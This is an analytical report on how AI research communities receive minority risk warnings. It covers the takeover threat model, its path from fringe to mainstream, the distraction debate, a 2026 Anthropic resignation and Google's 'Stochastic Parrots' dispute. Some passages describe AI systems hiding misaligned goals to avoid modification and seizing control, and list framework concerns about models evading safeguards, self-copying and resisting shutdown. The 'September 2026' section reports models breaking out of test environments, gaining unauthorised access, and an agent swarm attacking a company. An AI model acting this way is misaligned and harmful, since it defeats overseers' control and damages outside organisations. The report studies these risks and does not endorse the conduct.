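# How AI research communities receive minority warnings about risks outside the dominant threat model

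## What a dominant threat model is, and what counts as sidelining a warning

Researchers cannot study every danger of artificial intelligence (AI) at once, so a research community tends to settle on one account of what is most likely to go wrong. Its members use this account to decide what to fund, publish and recommend to governments. When a researcher occasionally warns about something else, colleagues may take up the warning, argue against it, ignore it or push the researcher out, and those involved often disagree afterwards about which happened. Such disputes range from the reception of Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who criticised his own field in 1976, to OpenAI's dismissals of safety researchers in October 2026. Outsiders find them difficult to judge because a researcher can describe losing an argument as suppression, while an organisation can pass off actual suppression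 as ordinary priority-setting.

### Terms

In computer security, researchers testing how well a system withstands attack first write a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe this usage for tests of AI models. In wider debates about AI, the attacker may be the system itself, or there may be no attacker. A threat model in the broad sense is a stated account of what could go wrong, how, and who or what would cause it.

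Misaligned takeover is the best-known example. Somebody builds a highly capable, autonomous AI system whose goals differ from its operator's. The system hides the difference so that nobody modifies it, and it seizes control because control would help with almost any goal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several published versions of this argument. The philosopher Leonard Dung's version has four premises and concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His third premise is that developers will build misaligned AI because alignment is an extremely hard technical problem, and his fourth is that such an AI will try to disempower people because that serves a wide range of objectives. Because the premises are listed separately, critics can say which premise they think fails.

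A dominant threat model is the one that most shapes a community's funding, hiring, publication and policy. The community's actions determine which threat model is dominant. If a company tests whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and delays a release when the results are bad, then biological misuse is part of its dominant threat model, regardless of what individual employees worry about.

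A minority warning is a warning, shared by few members of a community, about a risk that the dominant threat model omits or ranks low. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports an example from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist. She feared that people would build AI systems into banking and law before those systems could reliably follow social and legal rules. Trust in the institutions would then fail, much as in a bank run, and the economy might not recover.

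A secondary risk is one that a research community ranks below the main risk in its dominant threat model. Calling a risk secondary in this report describes that ranking without endorsing it. Discrimination by hiring software is a secondary risk for a group that works on human extinction, while a group that works on discrimination ranks the two the other way around.

A risk is actionable if identifiable people can take a specific measure against it now. Hate speech from a language model is actionable because the developer can remove hateful text from the training data and screen the model's output. Whether a risk is actionable has little to do with how highly a community ranks it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what their training text contains. Filtering that text is a remedy for both, though a community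 concerned with mass casualties will rank the two very differently.

From here on, "minority" refers to an opinion that few people hold, unless the text specifies the demographic sense of an under-represented group, such as women in much of computer science. A woman who warns of misaligned takeover in a laboratory where most colleagues share her fear is in a demographic minority but holds a majority view. Similarly, proof that an employer discriminated against someone is not proof that it suppressed their argument, although an employer may do both.

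### Dominance depends on the community

Researchers who identify with AI safety, the community focused on the behaviour of advanced systems and on catastrophic risk, have long treated misaligned takeover as the main threat, though it too began as a fringe concern. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for a study published by the research organisation FAR.AI. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, whether and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one, and what mistakes the field had made. Takeover was the most common story of catastrophe. Seven respondents accepted it to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. Alex Turner, one of the objectors, argued that language models had turned out to understand what users mean, contrary to the older idea that a machine would follow instructions literally, with disastrous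 results. He thought an AI would take over only if a human asked it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of takeover at around 1 per cent and the chance of a permanent, extreme concentration of wealth and power at around 5 per cent.

Seven out of 17 is less than half, but the others did not necessarily disagree, since not every topic came up in every conversation. The sample is also biased in different directions. McLean selected partly for diversity of opinion, which probably raised the share of dissenters, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a historically influential group that has long warned of catastrophic misalignment. But everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The interviews therefore support the fairly modest claim that takeover was the story told most often, in a field more divided than outsiders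 might infer.

The ranking may since have shifted. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the views of 59 attendees of an invitation-only summit on existential risk in February 2026. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), they leaned slightly on average towards fewer resources for work on takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14), and clearly towards more for work on takeover by humans using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state (+0.78). But respondents who expected AI capable of automating over 90 per cent of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later wanted less.

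The question was about changes at the margin, so the answers don't show that misaligned takeover had lost its place as the dominant threat model. A person can regard it as the gravest danger and still think that it already gets enough money. One critic also objected that the organisers had invited people from a single cluster of opinion and had recommended memos arguing for this change. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined how prominent the memos were, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading them.

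Peer-reviewed research has a very different focus. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large indexes of academic literature, followed citations from 11 influential works, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383 papers. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, where models perform badly because data are mislabelled, corrupted or unusual. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. They conclude that the safety literature is much broader than its public association with extinction implies.

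Two features of the method make that result more likely. The search terms included every variant of "robust", which brings in many ordinary engineering papers on noisy data, although the reviewers kept only papers that stated a need for safe AI. The review also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where, according to McLean's respondents, much AI safety research is published exclusively. The search ended in November 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. Their count is compatible with McLean's interviews because the two describe different populations that go by the same name.

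Harding and Kirk-Giannini examine what the term "AI safety" means. Their paper is philosophical, and its evidence consists of definitions and mission statements. They find that many researchers would endorse what they call the Safety Conception, on which any project that aims to reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. In practice, many speak and act on a Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. Others adopt an Engineering Conception, under which work counts if it uses the methods of safety engineering. Under either narrower conception, some work on harm loses priority before anyone has weighed its merits.

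How a field draws its boundary matters for minority warnings because it affects what members read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the Safety Conception is the best to adopt. They answer the worry that catastrophic risks would then get less attention by saying that work on those risks would still come first wherever it reduced more harm. This assumes that someone can compare, say, a privacy project with research on deceptive AI on a common scale, and such comparisons are a large part of what the communities disagree about. The texts they quote show that the Catastrophic Conception has prominent adherents, but not how common it is.

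AI ethics, the community centred on present and social harms, has its own dominant threat model, in which institutions deploy systems that reproduce and enlarge existing injustice. At the main conferences, AI ethics is no smaller than AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 relevant papers from 2020 to 2025, and classed 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. A dominant threat model is hard to find among AI experts at large. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants chose the three risks out of 24 that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by centralisation of power, chosen by 23.5 per cent. If the choices had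 been spread evenly, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5 per cent.

The companies that build the most advanced AI models put their dominant threat model in writing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the model-evaluation organisation METR, compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found shared concerns about biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that replicates itself or automates AI research. A later edition listed twelve developers with such policies.

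According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. Three categories qualify in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Biased hiring software would be unlikely to qualify, since employers discriminated before AI existed and a court can order compensation. A harm that builds up in small steps over years would also be unlikely to qualify, however large the total.

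OpenAI's framework also ranks some elements of the takeover story low. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company put a model's ability to conceal its capabilities, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent its own shutdown into separate "research" categories. The framework thus treats part of the dominant threat model in much of AI safety as a secondary risk. It still guides the company's decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI invoked it in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* when the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, among others, has a different list that adds harmful manipulation and loss of control. One company can therefore have two official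 threat models for two audiences.

The same companies are also businesses, for which the danger is that growth stalls or a competitor ships a better product first. Roytburg and Miller write that market forces favour capability over restraint because profit depends more directly on capability. They cite other work for this claim and do not test it. It is plausible as a general tendency, but showing that commercial pressure decided a particular case requires documents or testimony from that case.

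### A scale of receptions

Sidelining a warning means reducing its influence other than by answering its argument. Six responses cover most of what can happen to a warning, listed roughly in order of how much they harm the person who gives it.

| Reception | What happens | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answered on the merits | Someone addresses the warning's premises or data and accepts, amends or rejects it | A reply, review or decision record that engages with the specific argument |
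| Ignored | Nobody with influence responds | A search that finds no reply or action; for sidelining, also a sign that people knew of the warning and avoided it |
| Reclassified as another problem | Colleagues grant the concern and assign it to another field or team | The statement that assigns it, and a record of whether anyone there took it up |
| Discouraged | Someone with power over a career or a grant advises the researcher to drop or soften it | Messages, notes from the time or independent witnesses, and the adviser's own account |
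| Blocked from publication or decision | Someone with authority stops the text or keeps it from those who decide | The decision, its author, the stated reason, and the treatment of comparable work |
| Punished | An employer or funder imposes a loss because of the warning | The loss, and a link to the warning that is stronger than timing |

A rejection, even a brief one, can answer a warning on its merits if it addresses the argument. Arguments about priority are harder to classify. Two of McLean's respondents complained that many in AI safety had been too quick to dismiss AI ethicists' concerns on the grounds that extinction was "infinitely more important". That claim alone does not answer any particular warning, because it could be used to dismiss every concern short of extinction. A priority argument addresses a warning when it compares the size and likelihood of the two harms and what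 an additional researcher could do about each.

Most arguments are ignored. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conference series over six years. A researcher who read one every working day during that time would have finished about 1,500, or 1.5 per cent. The 6,442 papers on safety or ethics alone are more than four times that number. A paper that gets no response therefore needs no special explanation, and its author may have been unlucky, unclear or wrong.

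Silence is evidence of sidelining when other facts support that reading. Internal messages may show that the relevant people read the warning and agreed not to respond, similar work by better-placed authors may have received replies, or someone with a duty to answer, such as a reviewer or a company's risk committee, may have failed to. There is also an intermediate case, in which a topic is neglected without anyone intending it. Four of McLean's respondents thought that too many people in AI safety adopt the views of a few leading figures. Where that is true, people can overlook a topic because those figures happen not to discuss it.

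Reclassification is often reasonable, since a specialist in one danger may know little about another. Its effect depends on whether the concern reaches somebody who will work on it. Collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics is limited. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and that 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields. These figures cover only co-authorship, and researchers can read work by people they never write with. The figures still suggest that saying "this belongs to the other field" may amount to ignoring a warning, even when the speaker is sincere.

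Evidence for the last three receptions has to come from particular people and decisions. Advice to drop a topic may be a threat or a kindness, depending on who gives it and what follows a refusal. An editor who rejects a paper after a reasoned review has answered it. A manager who withdraws the paper without giving reasons has blocked it, and a manager who gives reasons unrelated to its argument may have blocked it too. Dismissals are the most disputed. The employer usually names another cause, such as a breach of confidentiality, and a dismissal soon after a warning is consistent with both accounts. It helps to know whether the employer treated other people who committed the same breach the same way, and whether the complaint about the breach came before or after the warning.

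A warning can meet several of these receptions at once. For example, a journal might publish a careful rebuttal of a paper after the author's employer has already fired her. These receptions don't show whether the warning was correct, since a community can punish someone for a mistaken claim or reject a correct one after a patient hearing.

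## How warnings of AI catastrophe moved from the margin to the centre

The warning that misaligned AI could take over was itself a minority view for most of its history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. For more than four decades afterwards, few AI researchers worked on what this might mean for people. When their professional association brought experts together to examine the question, they were mostly unconvinced.

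### What the sceptics argued

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of leading researchers to discuss the long-term future of the field. AAAI asked them to consider which public anxieties about AI were realistic and whether policies should constrain autonomous systems. The panel met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. One subgroup advised colleagues to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely, and to turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The panel also discussed privacy, malware that could learn about its victims, legal liability for autonomous systems, and machines that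 appear to care about people.

The chairs' report comes closest to giving a reason when it cites the pace of progress, which AI scientists themselves called somewhat disappointing. Horvitz and Selman contrasted this with the position of the molecular biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975, soon after learning to modify genetic material. Slow progress is a real argument, since it suggests that an intelligence explosion is far off. Much of the rest traces the public's fears to novels, films and futurists, which does not show that the fears are wrong. The chairs mention a rationale for scientists' "overall comfort" but do not explain it. Still, they left the question open. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was, and members generally supported research on verifying how complex systems behave.

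In February 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but that nobody could do anything productive about it yet.

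Ng made the comparison partly because he thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His evidence was that translation systems had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. He also saw no realistic path from existing software to a machine that "turns evil", and said most people he talked to did not think they were on the way to sentience.

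The translation example was a good argument at the time that human-level AI was far off. It is much weaker now because systems trained on huge amounts of text have improved greatly, although people still learn from far less. The remark about sentience does not answer the takeover argument, which does not require an AI to have consciousness or malice, only goals that differ from its operator's and the ability to pursue them. Ng's strongest point was that early work would be wasted, which could be true even if the danger were real, but he assumed this in the Mars comparison without showing it. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion of the interview ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), a commenter objected that Ng had picked a problem that would obviously be absurd to work on until several other things had happened. Another summarised the milder view of Yann LeCun, then head of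 AI research at Facebook, that human-level AI was not near but would raise important issues when it was, and that people should discuss these without acting yet.

### From *Superintelligence* to the extinction statement

Before Ng spoke, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had already set out the warning more fully in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a highly intelligent system can have almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make it humane. He also argued that most goals give a system reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, an idea called instrumental convergence. These arguments address the objection about evil machines, but not the objection that the risk is distant. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, disputes the case for AI catastrophe but traces its recent versions to Good and Bostrom.

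The book also benefited from readers such as Elon Musk, who recommended it publicly, and from its storytelling. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark made the danger easy to talk about, but that this did not mean the greatest risk lay there.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded, brought AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence together in Puerto Rico. Thousands of people then signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The mildly worded letter did not mention extinction, and the accompanying research agenda covered employment, law and software verification as well as the control of advanced systems. The letter made safety research respectable without requiring anyone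 to accept that AI might take over. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel, both signed. This was consistent with their earlier position, since their panel had already supported research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems.

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and in July 2015 the institute announced about $7 million in grants for 37 projects. Part of that money came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which became a major funder of the field over the following years. Grants pay people to develop and test an argument and to train students, whether or not the argument is right. The later growth in AI safety research is therefore partly a result of this funding and is not independent evidence that the warning was sound.

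Surveys suggest that the warning was less marginal among researchers than its public standing implied. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues approached 1,634 authors from major machine-learning conferences for a survey, and most of those who replied expected high-level machine intelligence within a century, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). The median respondent gave a 5 per cent probability to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and the median was again 5 per cent, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). It rose to 10 per cent when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI.

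These figures are rough. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together, yet it received the higher median. Most people approached in 2016 did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Still, the median was the same before and after six years of rapid progress. The surveys show no sign that the typical researcher had become much more pessimistic before the warning reached the centre of public debate in 2023.

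Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recounts that Hinton had believed general AI to be decades away but was now revising that estimate down, and that he put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. His revision bore directly on the sceptics' main argument, that general AI was far off. He also said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who had left Google in a dispute in 2020, were less existentially serious than his own.

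Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no argument, so its force came entirely from who signed it. The signatures showed that prominent experts took the danger seriously. This is some evidence about the danger, but weaker than a demonstration of how the catastrophe would happen.

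Evidence, prestige and money all contributed to the change. The performance of language models weakened the claim that advanced AI was centuries away. It did much less to show that such systems would try to seize power, a claim that still rested largely on theory in 2023. Funding had kept a research community going in the meantime, and Hinton and his co-signatories brought that community's conclusion to an audience that Bostrom's reasoning had not reached by itself.

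Many researchers who had seen the same evidence reached a different conclusion about timing. According to Brookings, 76 per cent of the 475 AI researchers surveyed by AAAI for a March 2025 report thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The survey predates the models of 2026, and a researcher could doubt current approaches but still expect better ones soon. Even so, the warning's prominence in 2023 did not mean that most of the field accepted its timetable.

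### The charge that the warning crowds out others

As the warning gained influence, critics objected that it took attention away from harms AI was already causing. Ng had made a version of this complaint earlier, when he told Stanford GSB (2017) that hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash a much more serious issue, the loss of jobs. In a June 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophic risks.

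*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk causes effects such as more hype, more investment in AI and a larger role for technology executives. The second is that talk with these effects distracts from present harms. The first could be false because ChatGPT may have caused the hype and investment, and worry about existential risk may have followed from them. The second could be false because more investment in AI does not necessarily mean less attention to discrimination or disinformation. The paper accepts that distraction is possible when people talk only about hypothetical future systems and explicitly play down current harms, or when executives resist regulation while promoting self-regulation.

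In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They assigned people to read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated statements about what AI could cause, how likely this was within ten years, or how large the impact would be.

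If the distraction hypothesis were correct, people who had read about existential risk would rate immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences Hoes and Gilardi found.

| Study | Participants | Change in ratings of immediate harms after reading about existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability +0.18 on a 5-point scale, statistically significant |
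| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Impact −0.42 on a 10-point scale, just short of significance after correction for multiple tests; likelihood +0.36, not significant after correction |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability +0.12 (5-point scale) and +0.14 (10-point scale); impact +0.11; likelihood +0.07; none significant after correction |

Only the fall in perceived impact in the second study supports the hypothesis, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The published figures for the third study imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a small distracting effect remains possible, but one as large as in the second study looks unlikely. The headlines did lead participants to rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the 5-point scale in both the first and third studies, so they had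 taken in what they read. In every group of the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against a simple psychological version of the distraction argument. But the participants were members of the public who had just read five headlines and could rate both kinds of harm as high as they liked. A foundation with a fixed budget, a regulator with ten staff or a student picking a thesis topic has to choose between them. Months of news coverage might also have effects that reading headlines in one sitting does not. Hoes is cautious too, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) states that the finding leaves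 open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

Evidence about institutions is thinner. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) says that researchers on existential risk rarely, if ever, discussed how contemporary systems could contribute to it. That would be a form of crowding out within one community, but the paper doesn't count publications to support the claim. Roytburg and Miller's nearly equal totals of safety and ethics papers show that AI ethics had not disappeared from the main conferences by 2025, but not how large it would have been otherwise. Funding presents the same difficulty. Musk's $10 million would have crowded out research on biased hiring software only if he, or someone he influenced, would otherwise have paid for that research. A proper test would compare the decisions of particular funders, journals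 or regulators before and after they took up existential risk.

### Why experts still disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated the reasons for experts' views on existential risk from AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academics, 16 per cent from people in industry and 9 per cent from safety researchers.

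Respondents tended to fall into two camps. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool were more likely to agree that people could always switch off a misbehaving system and that catastrophic risks were overstated, and they wanted general AI sooner. Those who saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Overall, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43 per cent thought such risks overstated and 42 per cent still thought, as Ng had argued ten years earlier, that general AI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

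Only 21 per cent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those less familiar with such ideas tended to be less concerned. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises.

Field's data only weakly support the idea that learning about AI risk makes people less sceptical of it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. The influence may also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The safety researchers in the sample probably strengthen the correlation, since they both know the terms and worry about the risk. Field recruited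 most of them through a fellowship that also funded his study. He also had respondents read a short passage, either a warning about technological risk or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the passages changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Longer study might have more effect, but this result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if somebody explained the argument.

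### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

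Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at over 10 per cent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

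Critics had long suspected a commercial motive. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) described the accusation that Anthropic engaged in "doom marketing", advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the investor David Sacks had accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Neither charge addresses the argument that AI is dangerous. But motives matter when the public has to rely on insiders' word, and Axios conceded that outsiders could not validate the warnings. Coxon's case fits the accusation poorly. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, and his complaint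 was about what the race would force companies to do in future.

The size of Coxon's audience does not show that he had better evidence than his predecessors. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's reach with the 6.1 million views of a similar post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, and attributes part of the difference to public hostility to data centres, which had grown sharply in 2026. He also cites research on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. True and false claims can both spread this way. Less than a year earlier, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had written that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation, and a post with 100 million views is not by itself sustained mobilisation.

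Stronger evidence had arrived over the summer, when AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Boak, 2026) reports that he cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and the attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet, a forecast people can check when the 12 months are up. The incidents provide evidence about whether developers can contain their systems, which neither Bostrom's book nor the 2023 statement could offer, though breaking into a company is still a long way from disempowering humanity.

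Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who heads xAI, supported the call to slow down. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause some training while they investigated the incidents, but that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Both companies were preparing to go public. Their leaders' statements had made loss of control central to the debate, but competition still shaped much of what the companies built.

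President Donald Trump rejected the warnings on 14 September, calling talk of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* also reports that he opposed new rules on the grounds that the government already had ample criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that restrictions would damage the economy and help China. Someone who thought AI extremely dangerous could accept these arguments against regulation, and calling the danger a hoax does not answer the case for it. Vice President JD Vance instead questioned the companies' motives, telling reporters that their request for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*.

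The dispute continued through the autumn. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in October that six AI companies had signed a White House accord, and in November that candidates who backed AI regulation had done well in the US midterm elections. By 24 November, AI companies were also facing lawsuits over loss of control. These lawsuits may require courts to examine particular incidents more closely than the public argument had.

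## Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, 2020–2021

In autumn 2020, researchers inside and outside Google wrote a paper surveying the risks of large language models, the text-predicting systems that now underlie chatbots. Google told the Google employees among them to withdraw the paper or remove their names. By the end of February 2021, both leaders of Google's Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had left the company, and thousands of people had protested.

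### What the paper warned of

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) drew on earlier studies, not new experiments, to ask whether language models could be too big. Emily Bender and her co-author Angelina McMillan-Major were both linguists at the University of Washington. The fourth author is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell.

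The first warning in "Stochastic Parrots" concerned energy and money. Emily Bender and her colleagues cited an estimate by Emma Strubell's team that one automated search for a better model design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Strubell's team also calculated that a tiny gain in English–German translation, 0.1 points on a standard quality score, cost about $150,000 in computing. Bender and her colleagues argued that these expenses shut out poorer institutions, while climate change harms people in places like Sudan and the Maldives, whose languages the largest models did not serve. They asked researchers to report energy use, count efficiency when comparing models, and weigh the environmental damage and expense before starting a project.

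The second warning was about training data. Developers collected more internet text than anyone could check, and some groups write far more of it than others. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67 per cent of Reddit's US users were men. Crude filters could make the imbalance worse. One widely used dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, which also removed writing by gay and transgender people. A model trained on such text repeats its stereotypes, and later models may learn from the output. Auditors can't fully fix this afterwards because they test only for the biases they think of. "Stochastic Parrots" recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting no more data than the budget could cover.

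Bender and colleagues also thought that the race to build larger models was misdirecting research. About 26 per cent of the papers they sampled from three leading language-technology conferences cited BERT, Google's language model. Such models scored well on tests of language understanding, but some of the scores fell sharply when researchers removed accidental cues from the questions. Bender and colleagues recommended studying how models reach their answers, trying methods that need less data, and holding "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why.

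The paper's title comes from its last warning, that readers may trust text no one is accountable for because they assume fluent text has a speaker who means something by it. According to Bender and colleagues, a language model only strings together forms it has seen, using statistics about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Extremists could also generate propaganda with little effort. Bender and colleagues called on developers to consult the people a system might harm before building it, and to investigate watermarks that would identify synthetic text.

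Google could have adopted most of these measures immediately, but the limit on data would have meant giving up the largest models.

### Confidence in larger models

The threat model that most AI safety researchers held played no part in this dispute. None of Google's reported objections involved existential risk, and Gebru had written in 2016 that she was not worried about machines taking over the world. Her paper challenged Google's confidence that larger models would be useful and that its engineers could manage their faults.

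*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes how committed Google was to this view. By October 2019, BERT was helping its search engine interpret long queries. In September 2020, 40 employees met to discuss the future of language models. Two responsible AI teams attended, but nobody had invited the Ethical AI team. The optimism continued after the dispute, and in January 2022 Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, used *Themes from 2021 and Beyond* (Dean, 2022) to predict advances that would benefit billions of people.

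Someone can be confident in larger models and still accept that they cause harm. According to Gebru's notes, the unnamed colleagues who objected to the paper claimed that Google had engineered all its uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. That would have been a relevant answer if they had shown how Google did this in each product.

### From internal review to Gebru's departure

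In October 2020 Gebru told Dean about the paper, and he replied that he was not an expert on the subject but would learn from reading it. She also told the communications department and Marian Croak, a senior engineering executive, who asked for a copy. Vice reported that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and that Google approved it the next day. The group then sent it to an academic conference on fairness and technology.

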